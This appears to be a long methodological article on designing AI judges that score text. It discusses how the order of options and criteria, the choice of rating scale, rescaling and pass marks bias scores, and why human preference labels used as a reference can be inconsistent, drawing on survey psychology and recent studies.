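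Sending each pair once and randomising which answer comes first takes fewer calls to the judge. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of equally good answers and always picks the first. If X comes first every time, X wins 100 to 0. Randomising the order brings the score to about 50–50, which is the right total, but each verdict still records a preference that the judge didn't have, and a model trained on the verdicts would learn from it.

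Swapping the order of the answers can't catch every case of this either. A judge that has no preference but is forced to choose may pick the longer answer. Since an answer's length doesn't change with its position, the judge then picks the same answer in both orders, which looks like a firm preference in the swap test.

### The order of the score options

When a judge scores a single text, its rubric usually lists the possible scores with a description of each. Xu and colleagues point out that this makes scoring a multiple-choice question, in which the judge picks the description that fits best. Position bias is harder to see here than when a judge compares two answers, since a judge could mostly pick the fourth option because of its position or because the texts are good.

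Their solution, *balanced permutation*, is to ask repeatedly with the scores in different orders, so that each score appears equally often in each position. For a five-point scale they use ten orders. They get five by starting with 1-2-3-4-5 and repeatedly moving the first score to the end (2-3-4-5-1, and so on), and the other five by doing the same with 5-4-3-2-1.

A three-point scale needs six orders. Suppose a text falls exactly between 2 and 3, and the judge picks whichever of those two scores comes earlier in the list:

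| Order of the scores | Score the judge picks | Place of that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | First half of the tie: second place |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | First place |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | First place |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | First place |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | First place |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | Second place |

The judge picks the score listed first four times, the one listed second twice and the one listed third never. If it had picked the same score every time, it would have picked each position twice. An uneven count therefore reveals position bias even when the right score is unknown. The average of 2.5 also describes the text better than any single score does. With the scores always in ascending order, the judge would have given the text a 2 every time.

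Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight judges from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team on conversations, stories and news summaries. Each judge wrote feedback before giving its score. With five options, an unbiased judge should choose each position 20% of the time. On the stories and summaries, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 26% to 28% of the time, while Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 29% to 31% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% throughout. The direction of the bias varies between models, so the human rule for written lists doesn't carry over to AI judges, and the direction has to be measured for each model.

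These percentages understate how often position changes the score. When a judge picks the last place 31% of the time instead of 20%, position must have changed the score in at least 11 of every 100 readings, and in more if some changes cancelled each other out.

Changing the instructions helped only a little. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options barely changed the average position effect, and writing the rubric as prose instead of a list increased it by about a fifth. Adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale helped most, cutting the effect by a third. Higher temperatures (more randomness in the judge's output) did not affect the bias. More reasoning effort, which the researchers could vary only for the two OpenAI models, did not reliably reduce it.

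Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted how many individual scores changed. They took a prompt with scores from 1 to 5 in ascending order, then reversed or shuffled the list, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. On BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human ratings, these were the shares of scores that differed from the original:

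| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% |
| Mistral Small | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% |

The study did not measure how many scores change when the judge gets the identical prompt again. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which should reduce such changes but doesn't always prevent them, so some of the reported changes may be noise. The models are also at least a year old. Even so, for several of them, simply changing the numerals seems to matter nearly as much as changing the order. GPT-4o's changed scores moved by about 1.2 points on average, but its correlation with human ratings was slightly higher with the list in descending order (0.584 against 0.567).

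Li and colleagues advise against random order because it tends to make scores less accurate, whereas Xu and colleagues recommend it. Their advice can be reconciled because Li and colleagues took a single score from a shuffled list, while Xu and colleagues averaged ten. Shuffling adds noise to each score, and averaging several scores removes much of that noise.

### What averaging over orders can and cannot remove

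Xu and colleagues describe a judge's choice as the sum of three influences. The attraction of a score ℓ in place *s*, for item *i*, is

u(i, ℓ, s) = γ(i, ℓ) + β(ℓ) + α(s)

where γ is how well the score's description fits the item, β is the judge's general liking for that score, and α is its liking for that place in the list. The higher the total, the more likely the judge is to pick the score. Balanced permutation gives every score the same share of good and bad places, so α no longer favours any of them. It does nothing about β, because the liking for a score moves with the score. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top mark to more than half the responses in Li and colleagues' tests, and no reordering would correct that kind of leniency.

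Averaging scores across different option orders also can't restore information that the judge never used. If a judge always picks the first option, whatever it says, every text will average exactly 3 on a five-point scale. That average has no position bias, but it is useless for comparing texts.

Averaging scores across different orders does help. In 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, averages over ten balanced orders correlated significantly better with human ratings than averages over ten readings of the usual order, though the largest gain was only 0.08. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones. Three orders captured 70% of the gain and five captured 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times captured 8%, so a few shuffled readings are a much better use of a fixed budget than many identical ones.

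Xu and colleagues also ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, and the winner under balanced orders differed from the winner under the usual order on 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties may account for part of this. A judge that reads the same order at temperature 0 gives nearly the same whole number each time, so several candidates can share the top score, while an average over ten orders can separate 4.1 from 4.3. That would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which had hardly any position bias, still changed its winner on 21% to 38% of prompts. Either way, a single reading isn't enough to establish which of several answers is best.

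### The order of the criteria

Some prompts ask for several scores at once, such as coherence, empathy and surprise for a story. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the scale the same and rotated the criteria. They used twelve orders for the stories, which had six criteria, and eight for the summaries, which had four.

They then tested whether each criterion's place in the order affected its score on the same item. For example, they compared the coherence scores a story received when coherence came first, second and so on, and checked whether the same places tended to get higher scores across all the stories. Because each story is compared only with itself, differences in quality between stories can't produce the result. The place of a criterion significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests.

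The gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest single gap was 0.80. For example, Qwen3.5-9B rated the stories' engagement about half a point above its usual level when that criterion came first, and a quarter of a point below when it came fourth. Chance alone would produce some gap, so the within-item tests are better evidence that the effect is real.

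The experiment can't show why a criterion's place in the list matters. Rotating a list mostly keeps its neighbours together, so each criterion came directly after only two of the others. A low score for empathy might affect the score for the next criterion, as people's answers about Russian reporters seem to have affected their answers about American ones, but this design would miss that effect between many pairs of criteria.

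Xu and colleagues conclude that a judge corrected for the order of score options can still be biased by the order of criteria. They ran the two experiments separately and never applied both corrections to the same prompt, but the criteria experiment strongly supports their conclusion. Its prompt gave only a range of scores, without a list of descriptions, so the bias appeared even though there were no score options to reorder. A prompt with both lists needs both shuffled. Balancing every combination for six criteria and five scores would take 120 readings, so drawing both orders at random for each reading is the practical choice, although its effect on the two biases together remains untested.

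### One criterion at a time or all at once

Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt removes criterion order. It should also reduce the *halo effect*, in which one impression influences every rating, so that a beautifully written essay also gets high marks for accuracy. Psychologists have documented this effect in human raters since 1920. An AI judge that lists its scores one after another could show it too, because each score becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next.

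For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch used separate prompts for their main results, then repeated the work with the whole rubric in one prompt. Under both arrangements, they found that cheap classifiers that return only probabilities could often replace language-model judges. This is some reassurance that the choice of arrangement won't overturn a comparison between judges. It is weaker evidence about the halo effect, because a judge's accuracy could stay the same while its ratings for different criteria became more alike. Human labels are also an awkward standard here, because if the raters had halo effects, a judge that shared them would look more accurate than one that rated the criteria independently.

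Even when each criterion has its own prompt, good prose can still raise a text's accuracy score, because the judge reads the whole text each time. The meaning of a criterion may also change when it stands alone. A judge may take "coherence" to mean the order of ideas when "fluency" is also listed, but may count clumsy sentences as incoherent when it isn't. The first abortion question may have similarly narrowed the meaning of the second for people. Defining what each criterion excludes would make scores from separate and combined prompts more comparable.

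Scoring each criterion with a separate prompt also takes more calls. With three shuffled readings per criterion, six criteria take 18 calls per story, compared with three calls when one shuffled prompt covers them all. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the cost rises by much less than the number of calls.

An auditor can check whether the extra calls are worth it by having the judge score the same sample with the criteria separate and then together, and comparing how strongly the criteria correlate. Some correlation is genuine, since good writers tend to be good at several things. But if coherence and empathy correlate at 0.4 when scored separately and at 0.7 when scored together, the stories can't explain the increase, because they are the same in both runs.

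## Choosing a rating scale

A prompt that asks for a score has to give the judge a range of numbers. In surveys, people answer the same question differently on a range of 0 to 10 than on a range of −5 to 5, even though both have eleven points and subtracting 5 turns the first into the second.

### How numbers change the meaning of labels

In 1988 a German polling institute asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. They answered on a ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", numbered 0 to 10 for some people and −5 to 5 for others. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report in *Rating Scales* that 34% of people with the 0 to 10 ladder chose 5 or below, while only 13% of people with the other ladder chose the same rungs, numbered −5 to 0.

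According to the researchers, "not at all successful" is ambiguous, and people used the numbers to interpret it. The label suggests an absence of success when it appears next to a 0, which describes plenty of ordinary lives, but outright failure when it appears next to a −5 on a scale with 0 in the middle. Someone who has had neither great successes nor great failures could therefore pick a low point on the first scale and a middle point on the second.

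People may also dislike giving themselves a negative number. Schwarz and colleagues could not rule this out, but two further experiments count against it as the main cause. In one, 101 students filled in an anonymous questionnaire, and the scale's numbers shifted their ratings of their parents' success about as much as their ratings of their own. The other had only 22 students, but they were judging a stranger and had no reason to flatter anyone. They saw his answer to a question about his health and guessed how often he had been to the doctor in the past month. Those who saw a −4 on the −5 to 5 scale guessed 2.2 visits on average, while those who saw the equivalent 1 on the 0 to 10 scale guessed 1.0.

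The shift can also go the other way. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) analysed interviews with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, who rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". When asked about the effect on people in the world, 82% chose a number below the midpoint on the −5 to 5 scale, compared with 71% on the 0 to 10 scale. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that negative numbers suited a subject people already saw as bad, and that the effect depends on the question. As with polarity and order, no fixed correction will work.

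Schwarz and colleagues advise matching a scale's numbers to the quality being rated. Toxicity runs from none to a great deal, so its scale should start at 0 and go up. Sentiment has a neutral point between negative and positive, so negative numbers make sense there.

### Ten judges on four scales

This advice fits AI judges fairly well. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. Each model used four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100.

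The researchers also wrote each prompt at three levels of detail. The shortest gave little more than the task and the scale. The middle one added instructions and three scored examples. The longest described the scale's anchor values, set out steps for reasoning and gave more examples. For comparison, people rated each sentence from 1 to 7, with either 10 people rating it for sentiment or 15 rating it for toxicity. The researchers converted the judges' scores to the same range.

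A judge's average rating differed from the human average by only 0.11 points, and just 7% of the combinations of model, scale and prompt were off by more than 0.3. But these averages cover hundreds of sentences, so ratings that are too high can cancel ratings that are too low. On individual sentences, the average gap was 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity.

The −3 to 3 scale was the main exception. Judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points higher than people did, while the average gap on the other scales was between 0.10 and 0.13. The obvious score for a harmless sentence is 0, but 0 on the −3 to 3 scale converts to 4 on the 1 to 7 scale, and the human raters' instructions defined 4 as "moderately toxic". The −3 to 3 scale didn't cause this problem with sentiment.

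Judging by the study's averages, longer prompts shrank the toxicity gap on the −3 to 3 scale, from about 0.4 points with the shortest prompts to about 0.15 with the longest. The longest prompts differed in several ways at once, so it isn't clear which addition helped. It may have been the description of the anchor values, because a judge told what −3 means has less to infer from the minus sign.

In the worst case, changing the scale without changing the prompt's level of detail moved one model's average toxicity rating by 0.93 points. When the −3 to 3 scale is left out, the largest shift falls to 0.29 points. Averaging one judge's ratings over three scales then also loses most of its benefit, lowering bias by less than 5%. Avoiding an unsuitable scale seems to matter more than averaging over several.

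The scale also affected which judge looked best. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three judges closest to human ratings of sentiment on the seven-point scales, but came eighth to tenth on the 0 to 100 scale. All the judges agreed closely with people on sentiment, so the differences behind these rankings are very small.

### Changing one feature of the scale at a time

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested sixteen scales that differed in three ways: whether the judge could use decimals, how many points the range had (3, 5, 11 or 21), and whether it was centred on zero. Five models rated the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1, divided that range into equal thirds (low, middle and high), and compared scales that differed in only one feature.

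Changing a single feature of the scale moved the average score by about 0.1 and put about one text in five into a different third (19.2% for allowing decimals, 18.2% for changing the number of points and 20.3% for centring the scale on zero). Toxicity ratings were by far the most sensitive, with 29% to 40% of comments moving to a different third, compared with 13% to 15% of news sentences and 8% to 10% of film reviews.

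Some of these changes would happen even with a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose a comment's toxicity is 0.3, in the low third. On a three-point scale, the nearest option is the middle one, at 0.5, so rounding alone moves the comment into the middle third. If comments were spread evenly, rounding would move about 17% of them on a three-point scale, but fewer than 2% on a 21-point scale. Jo and colleagues found that allowing decimals changed the category of 18% to 20% of texts at every scale length, so rounding can't explain most of the changes on the longer scales.

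The study had no repeat baseline, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the rest. It is unlikely to explain the largest effect, which went in one direction. When judges could use decimals, they put 12% to 22% of comments in the high-toxicity third of scales without negative numbers, and 47% to 52% in the high-toxicity third of scales centred on zero. They did so even though the prompt told them to give non-toxic text the lowest score.

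A rubric made almost no difference, which seems to contradict Vaugrante and Hagendorff's result for longer prompts, but the two studies added different text. Jo and colleagues divided toxicity into parts such as insults, threats and profanity, and described weak and strong evidence of each. This clarifies what toxicity means, but not whether a mild insult should get a −2 or a 1. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompts included descriptions of the scores and scored examples, which bear directly on that choice.

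### How many points to offer

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on all three scales. The items came from six benchmarks and included chatbot answers, news summaries and possibly toxic sentences. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if two sets of scores match in level as well as in order. The models' average score agreed most closely with the human average on the 0 to 5 scale (0.853), slightly less on 0 to 100 (0.840), and least on 0 to 10 (0.805).

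Vaugrante and Hagendorff favoured finer scales. Their judges' average error on individual sentences was 0.44 points on the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales, compared with 0.55 on the two seven-point scales. Bias, the gap between average ratings, was 0.08 on the finer scales and 0.15 on the seven-point scales.

The studies' results probably differ largely because of how they handled fractions. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so even their 0 to 5 scale could record fine distinctions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's seven-point scales took only whole numbers, but the human reference was an average, such as 3.4 on the 1 to 7 scale. The closest whole number, 3, is off by 0.4, whereas a score of 40 on the 0 to 100 scale converts to exactly 3.4. Rounding could therefore account for much of the extra error on individual sentences. Most of the extra bias came from the −3 to 3 scale,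 since the 1 to 7 scale had a bias of only 0.10.

The studies also used different human references. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared every judge with the same ratings from 1 to 7. In the other study, people rated on all three scales, so their agreement with the judges could fall because the people became less consistent. There is some sign of this on the 0 to 10 scale, where the people agreed with one another slightly less than on the other scales, while the judges agreed slightly more. Agreement among the six men was 0.836 on that scale, compared with 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale.

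These results don't establish that 0 to 5 is the best scale. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, and the best scale varied by benchmark, with 0 to 10 doing best on open-ended chatbot answers and 0 to 100 on judging how similar two sentences were. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o. The choice of scale mattered most for subjective tasks. When Li, Zhao and colleagues compared each judge's scores across the three scales, agreement averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers.

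For someone building a judge, it makes sense to allow decimals and to collect human ratings on the scale the judge will use.

### Two options

The shortest scale has two points, such as correct and incorrect. In a separate task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave the same ten judges 600 difficult exam questions, each with the correct answer and a response written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges marked the responses true or false with an average accuracy of 96.5%.

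Accuracy barely changed with the level of detail in the prompt, but judges were less lenient when prompts were longer. *Leniency*, which the study defines as the share of a judge's errors that wrongly pass an answer, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompts to 52.4% with the longest. It varied even more between models, from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Setting the models to reason less had little effect on accuracy or leniency.

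Because leniency is a share of errors, it can change a lot when few verdicts do. At each level of prompt detail, the judges returned 12,000 verdicts:

| | Shortest prompts | Longest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 406 | 475 |
| Wrongly passed | about 330 | about 249 |
| Wrongly failed | about 76 | about 226 |

The longest prompts prevented about 80 wrong passes and added about 150 wrong fails. Some of those fails may have followed from the prompts' instructions, which were to check the reasoning behind a matching answer and to fail a response with one critical error even if the final answer looked plausible. These instructions change the criterion, so a consistent judge should become stricter.

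The 96.5% figure partly measures agreement among the judges, because the researchers took the majority verdict as correct when at least 90% of the combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on a response. They decided the correct verdicts for the other 47 responses by hand, and the judges were right on those only 64.4% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency may partly reflect a preference for answers from a related model.

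### Labels on the points

A prompt can label only the ends of a scale or every point on it. Schwarz and colleagues cite earlier research in which people answered more reliably with every point labelled. *Should I Label All Scale Points or Just the End Points* gives the counterargument that people may disagree about what "somewhat favor" means, while numbers at least suggest equal steps.

Labels that describe what a text has to contain are more helpful than a string of adverbs, because "moderately toxic" and "quite toxic" are hard to tell apart. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's human raters also saw short descriptions that an auditor can check a sentence against. A 4 had a "clear offensive or derogatory implication" and a 5 had "strong insult or demeaning language".

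When AI judges are compared with human raters, the descriptions of each score need to match. The human raters' description of a 7 included language that "would likely be considered offensive by many people". In the judges' middle-length prompt, a 7 meant explicit hate speech, dehumanisation or a direct attack. A crude joke about no one in particular might get a 7 under the human definition but not under the judges', so a judge could follow its instructions and still appear to underrate toxicity.

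It is also harder to give every point on a longer scale its own label. Jo and colleagues had seven labels, from "not" to "extremely" toxic, for the eleven points of their toxicity scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, the practical choice is to describe a few anchor values and let the judge place texts between them.

### Favourite scores and the pull towards the middle

Judges don't use all the available numbers equally. According to *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a 2025 study by Licht and colleagues found that models bunch their scores around a few values. Jo and colleagues saw scores cluster on whole numbers and on the midpoint of the scale, but one judge in Li, Dou and colleagues' tests of score order favoured 4 out of 5.

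*Central tendency* is the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, studied it with a test for cognitive impairment in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Human scorers had rated the drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers selected 100 drawings at each score from 1 to 5 and the 97 available at 0, then asked several models to rate them.

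GPT-5 scored 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 as 1s, and 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5 as 4s. A summary figure would hide this pattern, because 92% of GPT-5's scores were within one point of the human score, about the same as for the best image model trained specifically on such drawings.

Some errors towards the middle of the scale are unavoidable, since a drawing that deserves a 0 can only be overrated. GPT-5's rate of these errors is therefore more informative when compared with the trained image model's. GPT-5 made them on 34.0% of drawings, compared with 25.6% for the trained model.

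GPT-5 seems not to have separated good from excellent clock drawings in the way the human scorers did. In Zhang and colleagues' data, it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, and to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can award extreme scores but tends not to when they are deserved. However, a judge that was merely reluctant to give top marks should still have given most of them to the best drawings.

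When the researchers added 30 scored drawings to the prompt as examples, five for each score, GPT-5 correctly identified 52% of the best drawings, up from 22%. For the worst drawings, the figure rose only from 35% to 41%. The researchers also removed the medical language from the prompt in case it was making the model cautious, but this made the scoring worse.

### Why converted scores are not comparable

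To compare scores from different scales, researchers usually convert them to a range from 0 to 1:

converted score = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

This is linear rescaling. It puts the ends and midpoints of two scales in the same places, which is correct only if the judge uses both scales in the same way. Suppose six messages increase in toxicity by equal steps, and a judge gives a harmless message a 0 on either scale:

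| Message | Score, 0 to 10 | Converted | Score, −5 to 5 | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 |
| D | 6 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 |
| E | 8 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.9 |
| F (extremely toxic) | 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 |

The judge ranks the messages identically on both scales, but the average converted score rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Dividing the −5 to 5 scores by 5 would fix the problem in this example, but only because we already know how the judge uses the scale. With a real judge, we would have to find that out by scoring the same items on both scales.

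Real answers show the same problem. After Schwarz and colleagues recoded both ladders from 0 to 10, people rated their success in life at an average of 6.4 on one and 7.3 on the other. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numbers an AI judge used for its scores. Shifting the range lowered the converted result by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, and by 5.6 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Across the scales tested, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that call for judgement, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

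Some reports divide a score by the top of the scale to get a percentage, which adds an avoidable error. A 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 is in the middle, but dividing it by 5 gives 60%.

### Pass marks

With a fixed cutoff, a modest shift in scores can cause a large change in decisions. A developer who blocks every message in the table with a converted score above 0.67 would block two of the six using the 0 to 10 scale and four using the −5 to 5 scale, even though the judge ranks the messages in the same order on both.

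A change of scale does more damage when many scores lie near the pass mark. In the clock test, Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 had similar average errors, at 0.67 and 0.75 points. But of the drawings that human scorers had given a 4 or 5, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 19% as impaired and GPT-5.4 flagged 55%. These figures compare models, but a change of scale that moved scores across the pass mark would have the same effect.

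The passing score also determines whether central tendency, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, changes the result. When GPT-5 gives a 4 to a drawing that deserves a 5, the patient still passes. If passing required a 5, the same scores would fail 78 of the 100 best drawings.

Pass rates are especially sensitive to the exact pass mark when the scale is coarse. Suppose a developer requires 80% and then replaces a 0 to 10 scale with a 1 to 5 scale. An 8 passed on the old scale, but a 4 on the new one converts to 75%, so only a 5 passes. If the judge gives a 4 to 45 out of 100 answers and a 5 to another 20, the pass rate is 20%. Lowering the requirement to 75% raises the pass rate to 65%. Collapsing a five-point scale into two categories requires the same choice of cutoff.

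Defining the pass mark by what an answer must contain is safer than defining it by a percentage. A developer who has to change the scale can have people mark a sample of answers pass or fail, run the judge on that sample with the new scale, and choose the pass mark that best reproduces the human decisions.

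## Collecting human preferences to check the judge against

Choosing a pass mark to match human decisions only works if those decisions are a sound standard. Like an AI judge, people can answer differently depending on the form of the question, and they are often asked about texts they have no reason to care about.

People also disagree with one another, which complicates comparing them with a judge. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of about 0.43, and the paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels. But a judge could do better. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and if they split two to one on the rest, a judge that always sided with the majority would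 match a randomly chosen expert 86% of the time (0.578 + 0.422 × 2/3). The agreement rate also doesn't explain why the experts disagreed. They may have wanted different things from a report, interpreted "better" differently, or had no real preference on many pairs.

### Answers without opinions

Political scientists have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when the same people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results a great deal.

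The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case, the *constructed preference*, in which a person has no existing ranking of the options and builds one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The considerations are real, so the answer carries some information, but the person may think of others if asked a different question or asked on a different day.

Preference reversals are the classic evidence for this. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared the gambles people chose with the prices they put on them. Many people would choose, for example, a 90% chance of winning $10 over a 10% chance of winning $80, but put a higher price on the second gamble. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amount of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. If so, there may be no single ranking behind both answers.

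Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that developers have worked hard on combining people's answers but have neglected to ask whether those answers are preferences at all. They extend the argument to AI judges, because agreement with non-attitudes is not evidence that a judge is accurate.

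### Do ratings and choices agree?

People can evaluate two replies by scoring each one or by choosing the better one. If their preferences are stable, they should usually choose the reply they scored higher.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for replies from an early open model, and separately asked which of two replies was better or whether they were equal. The two methods gave different results in 58% of 500 human comparisons, counting a tie under one method and a narrow preference under the other as a disagreement. The change of method can't account for the whole 58%, because people asked in the same way also disagreed a good deal. On the choice question, a fourth annotator matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

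There were still signs of a real reversal. Annotators tended to give higher scores to replies with more information, but to favour accuracy when choosing between two replies. Which model looked best also depended on whether people scored replies or chose between them. Bansal and colleagues built one system using choices and another using scores, and compared both with the original model. When people chose between replies, the choice-based system led the original by 11.2 percentage points and the score-based system led it by 5.3. When people gave scores, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

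In a newer experiment, reported in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries each used both methods. They talked to four models at once, then ranked the models and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The top-ranked model also had the highest rating in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.57. Ignoring ties, people put about 79% of the pairs of models in the same order both times. They gave both answers in one sitting and could remember the first while giving the second, so the true consistency of their preferences may be lower.

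Ratings agreed best with another numerical measure, the amount people said they would pay for each model. The two had the same favourite 72.3% of the time. Explicit preferences matched behaviour, such as which model people wrote to first, only roughly 30% to 39% of the time. Yet rankings and ratings put the four models in the same overall order. A developer who only wants to know which model people like best could use either method here, but for someone checking a judge's individual verdicts, about three in ten favourites would depend on the method.

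In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. One annotator's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the ends of the scale varied between annotators from 10% to 81%. Comparing pairs removes these differences in how people use the scale, but it doesn't record how good either item is.

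### The same person rating the same reply

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. PRISM's 1,500 participants talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them.

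Ghafouri and colleagues found near-identical prompts from the same person using an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so their similarity can be measured. In 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%), the person's scores differed by 15 points or more.

Most of these 136 pairs are weak evidence of inconsistency, because the search matched prompts but people were rating replies. Only 65 pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, people were scoring different texts and could reasonably give them different scores. Calculating a rate of inconsistency from the 65 would require knowing how many of the consistent pairs also had identical replies. A robustness check in the paper's appendix, using a much larger pool, found that 54.9% of pairs were inconsistent. PRISM showed people up to four models' replies to each opening message, so a search by prompt could easily pick up replies that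 deserved different scores.

The best evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by their likely cause:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
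| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar stock phrases as non-attitudes, and they take the strong link between content and category as support for their classification. But they assigned categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so the link largely results from how they classified the cases.

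Some of the scores may also have more ordinary explanations. Fifty is the middle of the slider, so a 50 may mean that someone never moved it. In later turns, PRISM showed two replies from the same model together, and two short replies can easily be identical, so some of these "repeats" may have been on the screen at once. The right score also depends on context, since "You're welcome" deserves a better score after good advice than after bad.

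People can rate much more consistently when the question is better defined. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Of 24 repeated ratings, 16 matched exactly for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none moved by more than a point. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the instability in PRISM has as much to do with the question, which asked people how much they liked a greeting, as with the people themselves.

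### Similar prompts with different harm scores

The other dataset was PluriHarms, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was one about trafficking children. No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold and found seven pairs of related prompts.

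Their main figure for PluriHarms is that ratings differed by 15 points or more in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). This counts some good judgement as inconsistency. In four of the seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful, for example because it targeted younger children. Their breakdown shows that in 106 cases, people rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as they should have.

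The three remaining pairs, which the researchers treated as equivalent, are more informative. People's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases, but the pairs varied widely:

| Pair | Average, first version | Average, second version | Differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
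| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor prompts show a clear shift in one direction. For the app prompts, large differences in individual ratings almost cancelled out, as random variation would produce. The study has no repeat baseline for PluriHarms, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their rating by 30 points if they had seen the same prompt again.

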